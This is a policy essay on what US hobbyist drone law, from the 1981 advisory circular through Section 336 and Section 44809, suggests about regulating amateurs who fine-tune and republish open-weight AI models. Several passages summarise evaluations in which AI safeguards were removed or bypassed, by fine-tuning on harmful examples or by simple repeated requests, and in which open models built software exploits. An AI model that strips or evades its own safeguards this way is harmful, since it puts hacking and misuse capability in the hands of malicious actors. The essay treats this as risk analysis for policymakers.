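# What hobbyist drone regulation teaches about governing amateur modification of AI models

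## Two hobbies: building drones and modifying AI models

A drone is an aircraft that flies with no person on board. The US legal term, "unmanned aircraft", includes model aeroplanes, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates hobbyists who fly radio-controlled gliders as well as those who fly camera quadcopters. Since 1981 the FAA and Congress have tried to leave hobbyists mostly alone while stopping the few who fly dangerously. They began by exempting hobbyists, then added registration and later Remote ID, a radio signal that gives a flying drone's identifier, its position and the position of its operator or take-off point.

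AI policymakers now face a similar group. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and many amateurs modify them. Most want something harmless, such as a better coding helper or a more inventive storyteller, but a few want a tool for abuse or fraud. The drone rules show how one government has dealt, over a long period, with amateurs who build and alter a useful and sometimes dangerous machine. Parts of that record may help in governing people who alter AI models.

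### Flyers, builders and buyers

The oldest part of the drone hobby is the model aeroplane club. The main US club body, the Academy of Model Aeronautics, dates from 1936. Its *AMA Member Safety Handbook* (2023) describes a safety programme that works through education and voluntary compliance. An adult pays the Academy $89 a year and gets $2.5 million of liability insurance and the use of its flying sites. The handbook puts membership at more than 180,000. According to the Academy's *October 25 2025 Minutes*, officers at a council meeting put the peak at about 150,000, in 2002, and counted 89,000 adult and senior members at the end of September 2025. The handbook's figure may include youth and other categories. There is good reason to prefer the officers' figures, since they were trying to close a budget gap at the time. They also estimated that half or more of the members now leave each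 year, and said that "government complications" rank with cost among the main reasons people give.

Builders came to drones through electronics. In May 2007 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired* magazine, started the website DIY Drones while trying to make an aircraft out of Lego robot parts. Anderson later recalled in the Linux Foundation's *Dronecode Taking the Internet of Things to the Skies* that phone makers were at the time driving down the price of motion sensors, satellite-positioning chips, cameras and batteries, and hobbyists could buy the same components. Within a year the group had an autopilot called ArduPilot, a circuit board and software that let a hobby plane fly itself. Mellis (2008), in *ArduPilot and other Arduino-based DIY Drones projects*, reported a price of $110 and noted that the builders published their source code and circuit designs as they went. By December 2010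 another group had copied the code and started its own version.

Anyone can still build a drone by buying a frame, motors and a flight board, loading the free software and adjusting its settings until the drone flies properly. ArduPilot's developers say their software is installed in more than a million vehicles. Hobbyists are their largest group of users, though survey firms, farmers and universities use it too.

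From about 2013 a third kind of hobbyist appeared, one who neither built a drone nor joined a club. That year the Chinese company DJI launched the Phantom, a small white quadcopter that could fly almost straight out of the box. Anderson's own company, 3D Robotics, shipped a ready-to-fly drone called the Solo in June 2015. In their project history, ArduPilot's developers list an incident with a Solo three months later as the first major news event over a misbehaving pilot of a vehicle running their software. The Academy and the drone industry's trade association tried to reach the new buyers with an educational campaign, Know Before You Fly, which they presented to Alaskan legislators in *Recreational UAS Piloting* (2016). A club can teach a careless member or expel him, but nobody had that role for people who bought their drones in a shop. Much of the drone law since then is an attempt to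 fill that gap.

### What a modifier does

Modifying an AI model starts with its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training is the long and expensive process that sets them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" for models whose weights the public can download and freely modify. It distinguishes the term from "open source" because many developers who release weights hold back the training data and code. Without these, an amateur can adjust a released model but will struggle to rebuild it. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) compares the weights to a cake, from which nobody can work out the exact ingredients and method.

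A few hobbyists train a model from scratch, but nearly everyone else starts with a model that someone else trained. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a family of language models that Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan and a collaborator trained from random numbers, using public data and rented graphics cards. Ganesan's two models have 130 million and 500 million weights, which is tiny compared with the models that companies release.

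Hobbyists usually start at a model hub, a website where people publish and download models. The best known by far is Hugging Face, which reported 13 million users and more than two million public models in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). A hobbyist downloads a base model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on new data to change how it behaves. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a general model that engineers retrain on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes songs in his style.

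Hugging Face's *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) shows how little work and money it can take to modify a model. It describes training Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 600 million weights, on programming-contest problems and their solutions. The user typed a one-line request to Claude, Anthropic's AI system, which can check the data, choose a rented graphics card at about 75 cents an hour and submit the job. The training run took about twenty minutes and cost about thirty cents. The finished model was uploaded to the hub automatically, under the user's name.

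Larger models cost somewhat more to fine-tune. For models of three to seven billion weights, Hugging Face suggests a budget of $15 to $40, using a shortcut called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers beside them. People share these extra numbers separately from the model, in files called adapters. A post on Hugging Face explains how to fine-tune a model of 14 billion weights on a graphics card that Google lets people use for free.

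Two other common changes need little or no training. Quantizing a model means storing each weight less precisely, so that the model is small enough to run on a home computer. Merging means combining the weights of two or more models, often by some form of averaging, in the hope that the result will have the strengths of each.

Hobbyists then publish what they have made, and others modify it again. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One language model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantized copies. Merges don't fit in a tree because they have more than one parent. The study could trace only the links that publishers had documented, and about a third of the models had no model card, the page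 where a publisher explains what a model does and what its risks are.

Modified models are hard to count for the same reason. In August 2026 Hugging Face found 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on its hub, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba's figure that month was more than 300,000, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Much of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. In March, Hugging Face's total was 113,000, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Most modified models have few users, and about half of everything on the hub has fewer than 200 downloads.

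Together, though, amateurs and other independents accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, according to Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries between the companies that train base models and the people who use them. These intermediaries quantize, adapt and repackage the models. The "independent" category includes anyone without an affiliation, so it covers freelancers who sell their work as well as hobbyists.

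The best picture of the hobbyists comes from *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run AI models on their own machines. Lee, Howison and colleagues sorted 52,518 posts by topic and read a sample closely. Members liked keeping their data at home and having a model that no company could change overnight. One used a local model in therapy work so that patients' information stayed private. Many also resented the refusals of commercial chatbots and sought out "uncensored" fine-tunes for uses from horror stories to erotic role play. Some sold custom models to companies. The posts come from one forum and end in January 2025. They offer little evidence about people who modify models for harmful purposes, who would be unlikely to discuss it there.

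### What tinkering gives, and what regulators fear

Amateur drone work has produced software with practical uses. In October 2014, ArduPilot's developers received their first report of a successful search and rescue by a plane running their software, which included finding a missing light aircraft in Florida. A delivery drone that flew on the same software entered the Smithsonian's air and space museum in 2016. Operators now use the software to inspect power lines, spray crops and support firefighters. These examples come from the project's own account, but the uses are ordinary enough to be believable.

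The gains from modified AI models are harder to see, since they are mostly better tools for other modifiers. Lee and colleagues describe WizardVicunaLM, a fine-tuned model whose maker could not afford to train larger versions. Other forum members donated computing power, trained three larger versions with up to 30 billion weights, and shared them in compressed forms that more people could run. Another member wrote PocketPal, an app that runs a chatbot entirely on a phone, and opened its code after other members responded warmly. Hobbyists on the forum also backed GGUF as a common file format for home use, and Hugging Face's own tutorial now covers converting models to it. Özcan and colleagues, who favour some limits on release, accept that open models help research and widen access, but they found few studies that measured the economic benefit.

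Regulators worry about what drones can physically do. The FAA is most concerned about collisions with crewed aircraft, then about injuries to people below. Neighbours and privacy campaigners worry about cameras over back gardens. Police and security agencies are also concerned about weapons and smuggling.

The most immediate harm from modified AI models is sexual imagery of real people, including children. Nobel and colleagues place it at one end of a range of harms, with biological weapons at the other end and cyberattacks in between. Özcan and colleagues report broad agreement among experts that future models will probably help people of average expertise create new pathogens or automate cyberattacks. Developers try to prevent such uses with safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the model's weights can remove them.

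The evidence for these fears is uneven. Fake sexual images are already a common form of abuse. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025, but warned against taking comfort from that. A year later the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, who supports open weights, wrote in *Responsibility follows control* that he still knew of no public evidence that any such model had made mass-casualty harm much easier, but thought it was "just a matter of time". The members of r/LocalLLaMA whom Lee and colleagues studied were less worried, arguing that bad actors will always exist, whatever models are available. The same is true of drones, and Congress chose to regulate them anyway.

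### The law so far, and the question

US drone law reached its present form in six main steps:

- **1981:** The FAA issues an advisory circular that asks model flyers to follow voluntary safety standards.
- **2012:** Congress passes Section 336, which bars the FAA from making new rules for hobby flights under the safety guidelines of a community-based organization, meaning a hobby body such as the Academy.
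- **2015:** The FAA orders hobbyists to register; a court strikes the order down in 2017 and Congress restores it the same year.
- **2018:** Congress replaces Section 336 with Section 44809, a narrower exemption with more conditions.
- **2021:** The FAA publishes its Remote ID rule.
- **2024:** The FAA begins to enforce Remote ID in full.

Other tools grew up around these steps, including weight limits, approved flying sites, restrictions that manufacturers build into the aircraft, and fines. Each puts a duty on someone the government can identify, usually the pilot, the manufacturer or the club. Open weights spread control over more people. *Responsibility follows control*, by Drupal's founder, distinguishes the developer who trains and releases a model, the hub that distributes it, the person who fine-tunes it and the company that builds it into a product, and proposes different obligations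 for each. Which of the drone tools could govern a modified model, and which of these people would have to comply?

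## What changes when the thing being governed can be copied

Drone rules depend on some basic facts about flying. A drone is a single object, so if the police confiscate it, the owner cannot fly again without buying or building another. The operator is usually nearby, because US law requires recreational flyers to keep the drone in sight or have a spotter beside them who can see it. Dangerous flying happens outdoors, in airspace the FAA already regulates, where a neighbour or an airline pilot may notice. Even an unnoticed flight ends soon, when the battery runs out.

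A downloaded AI model has none of these properties. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", since anyone who has the weights can go on copying and sharing them indefinitely. The developer cannot stop people from using such a model and cannot reliably repair it. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can fix a flaw for every user at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix to an open model reaches only the people who choose to install it. Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM open-weight models.

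The model also runs in private, on a home or rented computer, so its developer cannot watch for abuse or trace a harmful act to a particular copy. Tse and colleagues suggest watching indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on similar closed models and the modified versions that people post publicly, but accept that most use would remain invisible. Licence terms give little extra control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users applied Meta's open-weight models to military purposes that the licence explicitly forbade.

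Perhaps the largest difference is that anyone can use a modification that one person makes. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four tiers. Ordinary users run what they find, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can rework a model thoroughly, and a few well-resourced actors have means comparable to the original developer's. But a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download, which makes the tiers matter less. Removing safeguards is often easy. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful training examples undid a model's safety training, and an attacker could get the examples by asking the model to write them.

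### Why 99% compliance may not be enough

Suppose a rule forbids a dangerous kind of drone flight, and a share c of the owners who would otherwise make such flights obey it. The number of dangerous flights is then roughly proportional to 1 − c. If there are 500 such owners and 99% comply, five keep flying dangerously and the public faces about a hundredth of the earlier danger, which most regulators would be very happy with.

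Now suppose that 500 people could each make the same dangerous modification to an open-weight model, and that a rule leads each of them to withhold it with probability 0.99. The expected number who publish is again five. But the harm now depends very little on that number, because anyone can duplicate the first copy at almost no cost and the other four add little to it. What matters is whether anybody publishes at all. The chance that all N people hold back is c multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one copy becomes public is:

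1 − c^N

If 500 people could each release a dangerous model, and each independently has a 99% chance of obeying a rule against it, the chance that at least one releases it is about 99.3%. Without the rule, it would be 100%. The same compliance rate that prevents nearly all dangerous drone flights barely changes the chance that the public can get the dangerous model.

The numbers are invented, and the result changes a good deal with them:

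| People able and inclined to make the modification (N) | c = 90% | c = 99% | c = 99.9% | c = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 39% | 5% |

With 500 potential publishers, keeping the chance of a leak near 5% would require 99.99% compliance, which no law aimed at hobbyists is likely to achieve. With ten, 99% compliance would keep the chance to about 10%. The argument's strength therefore depends on how many people could make the modification. Many people could remove refusals, since the work is cheap and many hobbyists want the result for harmless reasons. Teaching a model something dangerous that it does not already know takes scarce data and expertise, so the number of people who could do it may be small enough for rules to matter.

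The formula assumes that the N people decide independently, but they read the same forums, fear the same prosecutions and copy one another. If there is an even chance that the rule catches on and 99.9% comply, and an even chance that it doesn't and only 98.1% do, average compliance is still 99%, but the chance of a public copy falls from 99.3% to about 70%. Shared influences generally make the formula overstate this chance. The formula understates it if c is a fixed share of people rather than each person's probability, because if exactly 1% of 500 people break the rule, there will certainly be five public copies.

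The formula also assumes that somebody finds every public copy, manages to run it and gets something useful from it. If q is the chance that a given copy gets that far, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − (1 − c)q)^N, and with q at one in ten, the 99.3% drops to 39%. A regulator who cannot raise compliance any further might still benefit from making copies harder to find or use.

### Friction and hardware

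There is some evidence that such obstacles are real. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, though highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. But downloading a model whose safeguards someone else has removed is easier than removing them, so the main obstacle is probably finding such a model.

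It helps that a small share of open-weight models receives a large share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues listed the 200 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in each week from June 2020 to August 2025. The lists contained only 2,875 models, about 0.15% of the 1.88 million on the hub, but these accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Download counts are a rough guide to use, because automatic software repeatedly fetches some old models. Even so, a hub that removed a handful of popular dangerous models would put them out of reach of many casual users, at least until they looked elsewhere.

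How much this friction achieves depends on the type of harm. Someone who wants a fake sexual image of an acquaintance is probably a casual misuser, and each additional misuser means more victims. If half of these people give up because the tool is hard to find, there may be roughly half as many victims, the same proportional effect as with drones. A group that plans a serious cyberattack or wants to make a pathogen needs only one copy and will spend the time needed to find it. Friction does little to stop such a group, so the copying argument applies almost in full.

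Hardware is the other obstacle. Half of the models people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights or fewer, according to Longpre and colleagues, though a minority of very large ones raised the mean to about 20 billion. The most capable open models are far larger. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights. Only about 32 billion are active at a time, which makes the model faster, but the computer must still store the rest. At half a byte per weight, the whole model takes up about 500 gigabytes, while a good graphics card for a home computer holds 24 or 32. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger of the largest models being misused comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

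That conclusion looks weaker if people can rent the hardware. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, Z.AI's open-weight model of August 2026, on a known weakness in how software makers release fixes. Mozilla, Firefox's maker, publishes the code of a security fix before the updated browser reaches users. The model worked backwards from such fixes to the flaws behind them and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 worth of computing. Few hobbyists would spend that on a weekend project, but it is a small sum for a criminal gang. The hardware obstacle also weakens as small models improve, and hobbyists are lowering it further with quantized copies and file formats suited to home computers.

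### Drone software copies too

The copying problem partly applies to drones too. ArduPilot's code is free to copy, and hobbyists share design files for frames and other parts that anyone can print at home. If someone publishes a version of the flight software without its safety limits, anyone can get it, and the formula 1 − c^N applies to that file as it does to a model.

US regulators have mostly governed drone flights rather than the files. Their rules cover where and how high a drone may fly and what signal it must send in flight. This is possible even though people copy the files in private, because a file does no damage until someone buys motors and a battery, assembles a drone and flies it outdoors, where the FAA already oversees flight.

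Some misuse of AI, like drone flight, involves a step that other people can observe. A person who uses a model to help design a pathogen must still obtain the DNA, and Tse and colleagues list mandatory checks by DNA suppliers among the defences a society can build. A fake image does most of its damage when somebody sends or posts it. A regulator could focus on those steps and punish misuse without restricting the weights. The comparison is loose, though, because a drone pilot has to be within radio range of the target and can threaten only one place at a time, whereas an attacker with a modified model can be in another country and try thousands of computers in a night. Fraud by text message also has an observable step, but the messages look much like ordinary correspondence.

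### How far open models trail closed ones

Copying a model matters only if the model can do something dangerous. The most capable models have consistently been closed, so people estimate how soon dangerous abilities will become copyable by measuring how long it takes an open model to match a closed one.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open models trail the frontier by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate rests on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about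 as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

The second kind of test simulated an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI thinks it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro did not get as far as a weaker closed model. AISI treats these results as the weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and a model with enough hacking skill may still fail to sustain a long task. The simulated networks also had no defenders. AISI did little to optimize the open models' performance, so their true ability is probably somewhat higher than measured.

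Two of its side findings are relevant to the friction argument. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who got past V4-Pro's few refusals by asking again. The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Other estimates are similar but disagree on the trend. On a broad index of ability, the research group Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026. For cyber skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models and found a delay of six to seven months, which *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) repeated in October. This does not show that the gap has widened since July, because Barry and AISI used different tests. But AISI had warned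 that its figure might not hold, because two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever recorded. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, and later found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on a test of building working attacks.

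Measuring the delay in months can also mislead, because open models may match closed ones on popular tests and still do worse in practice. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argued this in spring 2026, and AISI found a longer delay on the network attack than on the short tasks, which fits the claim. Still, the recent estimates suggest that a cyber ability found only in closed models today may well be available to copy within a year.

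No single developer can do much about this. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. The formula applies to companies as well as hobbyists. If ten developers could each publish a model with some dangerous ability, and each has a 90% chance of holding back, there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes.

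### What an open model adds

People who want to misuse an AI model already have search engines, textbooks, ordinary hacking tools and closed models that they can sometimes trick, so the question about any open release is what it adds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines "marginal risk" as the added risk of releasing AI openly, compared with existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. A marginal risk in this sense can be large. The dispute over open weights is mainly about marginal risk, and a regulator who accepts the copying argument still needs to address it, because being unable to recall a copy hardly matters if the copy adds nothing.

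*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2026) is the best-known attempt to measure this risk before a release. Wallace et al. fine-tuned gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, to be as dangerous as they could make it. For cyber risk, they trained it on hacking contests. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level at which the company's policy treats a model as highly dangerous in biology or hacking. Its biological capabilities might have been slightly greater than those of other open models. Wallace et al. concluded that the release would do limited new harm.

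This test is more demanding than checking whether the released model refuses bad requests, and it fits the copying argument well because it measures what the most capable modifier could do. However, OpenAI was judging its own product. The comparison with closed models is also difficult, because misusers don't have access to a model whose provider monitors users and bans some of them as fully as they have a file on their own disk. An open model that only equals a closed one may therefore add considerable risk. The stronger part of OpenAI's case is that even the modified gpt-oss stayed below the danger threshold.

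Comparing each model only with the ones before it can also hide growing risk. If every release adds 5% to the risk, each will look harmless beside its predecessor, but the total will have doubled after fifteen releases. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" scenario and proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first, then measuring every release against it. Tse and colleagues share this concern and recommend that developers periodically review the accumulated risk. They also recommend a lower threshold for dangerous capabilities in open models than in closed ones, because closed models have other protections. They add that most evaluations still fail to compare open models systematically with existing tools, so many confident claims about marginal risk, on either side, have little evidence behind them.

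GLM-5.3 has become the test case. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. They judged that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though it also helps defenders. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models. Z.AI says, in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, that it released the model first to vetted security partners, then more widely, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. The two accounts are compatible, since a staged release gives defenders some time, but once the weights are published, the only safeguard left is the model's own training to refuse.

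Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, took the opposite view in the autumn, arguing that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden change in kind. A wave of critical software flaws followed, which people named Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what would be an expensive and difficult adjustment. He also discussed the Firefox experiment, where finding the flaw is one step among several and an attacker with a working exploit must still get people to visit the page. It is hard to say how much of October's trouble came from open models, because defenders were also using closed ones to find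 flaws. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 with Mythos Preview.

It is unsettled whether defenders gain as much as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend against a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, expects such tools to stop millions more attacks. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, called this overstated because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. His argument seems stronger for organizations with few technical staff, and the Firefox experiment supports it, since the exploits worked before users received the fix. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further, reading a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of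 five English-speaking countries, as an admission that governments can no longer keep strong hacking tools out of the wrong hands.

Amateurs who modify models start from weights that are already public, so they add only the risk that the modified version poses beyond the original. If a few repeated requests are enough to get past a model's refusals, a hobbyist who removes those refusals saves misusers some trouble but gives them few new abilities. A hobbyist who trains a model on specialist data about pathogens may add much more risk. On this reasoning, most of the danger in a model such as GLM-5.3 comes from the company's decision to publish it, and a rule for hobbyists would do the most good by targeting the few modifications that teach a model something dangerous.

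## Exempting hobbyists from the rules

A government can deal with amateurs by exempting them from its rules. The FAA did this with model aircraft for decades, first by custom and then under a statute that Congress passed in 2012 and repealed in 2018.

The custom took the form of advice. *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (1981), a one-page FAA circular, encouraged model flyers to follow safety standards voluntarily. It advised them to choose a site away from populated areas, test new models before flying them in front of spectators, stay below 400 feet, tell the airport before flying within three miles of it, and give way to full-sized aircraft. There was no penalty for ignoring the advice, because the FAA thought most modellers "do exercise good judgement". The FAA was already recommending the 400-foot limit in November 1972, according to a notice reprinted on the hobby website Airplanes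 and Rockets.

In 2007 the FAA divided civilian drones by purpose. Companies became subject to mandatory rules, while hobbyists kept their voluntary standards. The agency said that nobody flying for business could rely on the 1981 circular.

### The 2012 exemption

Congress turned the custom into law in Section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012. Under it the FAA could not make "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", or regarding an aircraft still under development as one, if five conditions held:

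- The owner flew the aircraft strictly for hobby or recreation.
- The owner followed a community-based set of safety guidelines, within the programming of a nationwide community-based organization.
- The aircraft weighed no more than 55 pounds, unless such an organization had certified it through its own inspection programme.
- The aircraft gave way to crewed aircraft and did not interfere with them.
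- The owner notified the airport before flying within five miles of it.

By definition, a model aircraft also had to stay within sight of the person flying it. The FAA could still act against anyone who endangered the airspace.

Congress wrote the condition about guidelines with a group like the Academy of Model Aeronautics in mind. The negotiators who settled the final text explained that a "nationwide community-based organization" meant a membership association that represents aeromodellers, gives them comprehensive safety guidelines, works with schools and government bodies, and speaks for its members to federal agencies. That closely matches the Academy, which thanked tens of thousands of members for the letters and phone calls that helped to win the provision. The negotiators also replaced a reference to sports, competitions and academic purposes with "hobby", so a university that flew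 a model plane for research fell outside the exemption.

### Deciding what counts as a hobby

Congress did not define "hobby or recreational", so the FAA's *Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft* (2014) used the dictionary meaning, a pursuit outside one's regular occupation, and gave examples. The exemption covered people who flew a model aircraft to take photographs for themselves, to see whether their vegetable patch needed water, or to move a box from one point to another for fun. It did not cover an estate agent photographing a house for its sales listing, a commercial farmer checking whether a field needed water, or anyone delivering packages for a fee. Free delivery with a purchase was also excluded, because the flight served a business.

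The two flights in each pair could be identical in height, distance and danger to anyone below, but the FAA classified them by what the operator hoped to gain. People argued about borderline cases. In 2014 the pilots' association AOPA quoted an FAA official named Williams as saying that "a lot of folks" wanted to stretch the definition.

The FAA read the line-of-sight condition just as strictly. It concluded that operators had to watch the aircraft with their own eyes. This excluded people who flew using goggles that showed the view from an onboard camera, even if they had a lookout beside them. At least one hobby organization permitted such flying at the time.

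A flyer who failed any of these tests was regulated much more harshly. Before 2016 the FAA had no general rules for small commercial drones, so anyone who wanted to fly one for business needed individual permission. Ravich, a law professor and former general counsel of the drone company PrecisionHawk, reports in *Grounding Innovation* (2018) that the agency issued only 423 of the main kind of authorization in 2013, and calls this a de facto ban. A hobbyist who had flown under almost no rules therefore had almost no chance of flying legally after selling one aerial photograph. The gap narrowed in 2016, when the FAA adopted Part 107, which lets a person who passes an exam fly a small drone commercially.

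### Taylor v. Huerta

In December 2015 the FAA ordered owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register. John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, sued and argued the case himself. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), a unanimous court agreed with him in an opinion by Judge Brett Kavanaugh.

The FAA mainly argued that it had made no new rule. It said that federal law had long required owners to register their aircraft, including model planes, and that it had merely chosen not to enforce the requirement against hobbyists. Kavanaugh rejected this because the FAA had created a new registration process, with a fee and possible prison terms, for people who previously had no obligations to the agency. The FAA also argued that registration would make flying safer. Kavanaugh accepted that it might, but held that Section 336 still prohibited the rule and that Congress was free to change the law. "Statutory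 interpretation does not get much simpler," he wrote. Taylor lost a separate challenge to flight restrictions around Washington because he filed it too late.

The Heritage Foundation welcomed the ruling in *Federal Drone Registry Declared Unlawful* as a check on an agency that had ignored Congress and threatened hobbyists with felony charges. The FAA offered refunds of the $5 fee and deleted people's records on request, according to Unmanned Aerial's *Hobbyist Drone Registration Officially Back*. About seven months after the ruling, on 12 December, President Trump signed a defence bill that restored the registration rule, as Roberson (2017) reported in *New Drone Provisions Enacted Through National Defense Legislation*. The bill left the rest of Section 336 unchanged, so the FAA still could not make hobbyists carry a remote identity signal.

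### Why the exemption failed

*House Passes FAA Reauthorization Bill*, the law firm Wiley's 2018 analysis of the proposed replacements for Section 336, explains that Congress designed the section for a fairly small community that had built and flown model aircraft for decades. Ready-made drones began to arrive in about 2013, a year after the Act. Many of their buyers assumed that the exemption covered anyone who flew for fun, and never looked at the Academy's procedures. An FAA official told a House subcommittee in 2018 that this mistaken belief was the "most significant challenge" the agency faced in bringing drones into the airspace.

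Angela Stubblefield, an FAA security official, told senators in her *Statement of Angela H. Stubblefield* (2018) that the great majority of illegal flights were probably errors. The FAA wanted basic rules for everyone so that police could tell apart "the clueless, the careless, and the criminal". At a House roundtable, she called the hobbyist exemption an "insurmountable challenge" in dealing with drones that enter prohibited airspace, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *House Subcommittee Roundtable Agrees on Expanding FAA's Authority to Regulate Drones*.

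The hobbyists had a good argument that this was unfair. The Academy replied that it had managed its members safely for more than eighty years, which left the FAA free to work on commercial drones (JD Supra, 2018). It claimed 200,000 members, well above the peak that its officers later gave. It also accepted that heavier and more sophisticated drones should identify themselves remotely. Andy Argenio, a model flyer, went further in *FAA Misrepresents the Facts About 336 at the House July 11, 2018*. He pointed out that the exemption protected only people who flew under a hobby organization's guidelines, so the FAA could already regulate the careless newcomers. And since a model flyer has to keep the aircraft in sight, anyone who sees the aircraft can usually find the flyer.

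Argenio was right about the law. In *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018), decided the same month, Judge Merrick Garland ruled against Taylor in a second case and described Section 336 as a safe harbour. A model aircraft that failed any of the five conditions was outside it and had to follow Part 107. The FAA had lost in 2017 only because its registration order applied to every model aircraft, including those that met all five conditions.

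In practice this did not help the FAA much, because a police officer who sees a quadcopter over a stadium cannot tell whether its owner follows a club's guidelines, and the owner may not know either. The agency needed some duty that applied to everybody, such as carrying an identifier, but it could not impose one on people covered by the exemption. Daniel Elwell, its acting head, told a drone convention that September that "the FAA's hands are tied", according to AOPA's *Elwell*. The Academy's safety record, however good, was evidence only about its members, not about the new buyers. By then the FAA estimated that more than a million small drones were in private hands, according to AOPA's *Senate poised to repeal model aircraft protections* (2018), which also gave a forecast of two million for 2019.

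Ravich makes a broader case against strict rules, writing about commercial drones but raising a complaint similar to the hobbyists'. He argues that regulators acted on fear instead of data, and that drones should be a "permissionless innovation" that people may use freely unless someone can show good reason to restrict them. The government would then deal with reckless operators individually, after the fact. He thinks the permit system burdened careful companies and did nothing to deter the rest.

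His evidence that the FAA was slow and its permits badly designed is strong. The alternative, punishment after the event, is harder to judge because it depends on enforcement. Stubblefield reported in June 2018 that the FAA had opened 74 cases over unsafe or unauthorized drone flights, after processing more than a million registrations. Section 336 never prevented the FAA from pursuing dangerous flyers, so hobbyists had been flying under something like Ravich's system for years, and the agency had brought few cases.

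### The 2018 replacement

The House considered two fixes. Representative Mark Sanford proposed a narrower exemption for traditional model aircraft and a new legal category for casual flyers. Representative Peter DeFazio proposed letting the FAA apply general drone rules to hobbyists as well. The House passed both, although they contradicted each other. When Congress finished the bill that October, it kept DeFazio's wording, which is now part of Section 44809, the *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft*.

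| | Section 336 (2012–2018) | Section 44809 (since 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strictly hobby or recreation | Strictly recreation |
| Guidelines | From a nationwide hobby organization | From a hobby organization, developed in coordination with the FAA |
| Sight | Operator must see the aircraft | Operator, or an observer standing nearby, must see it |
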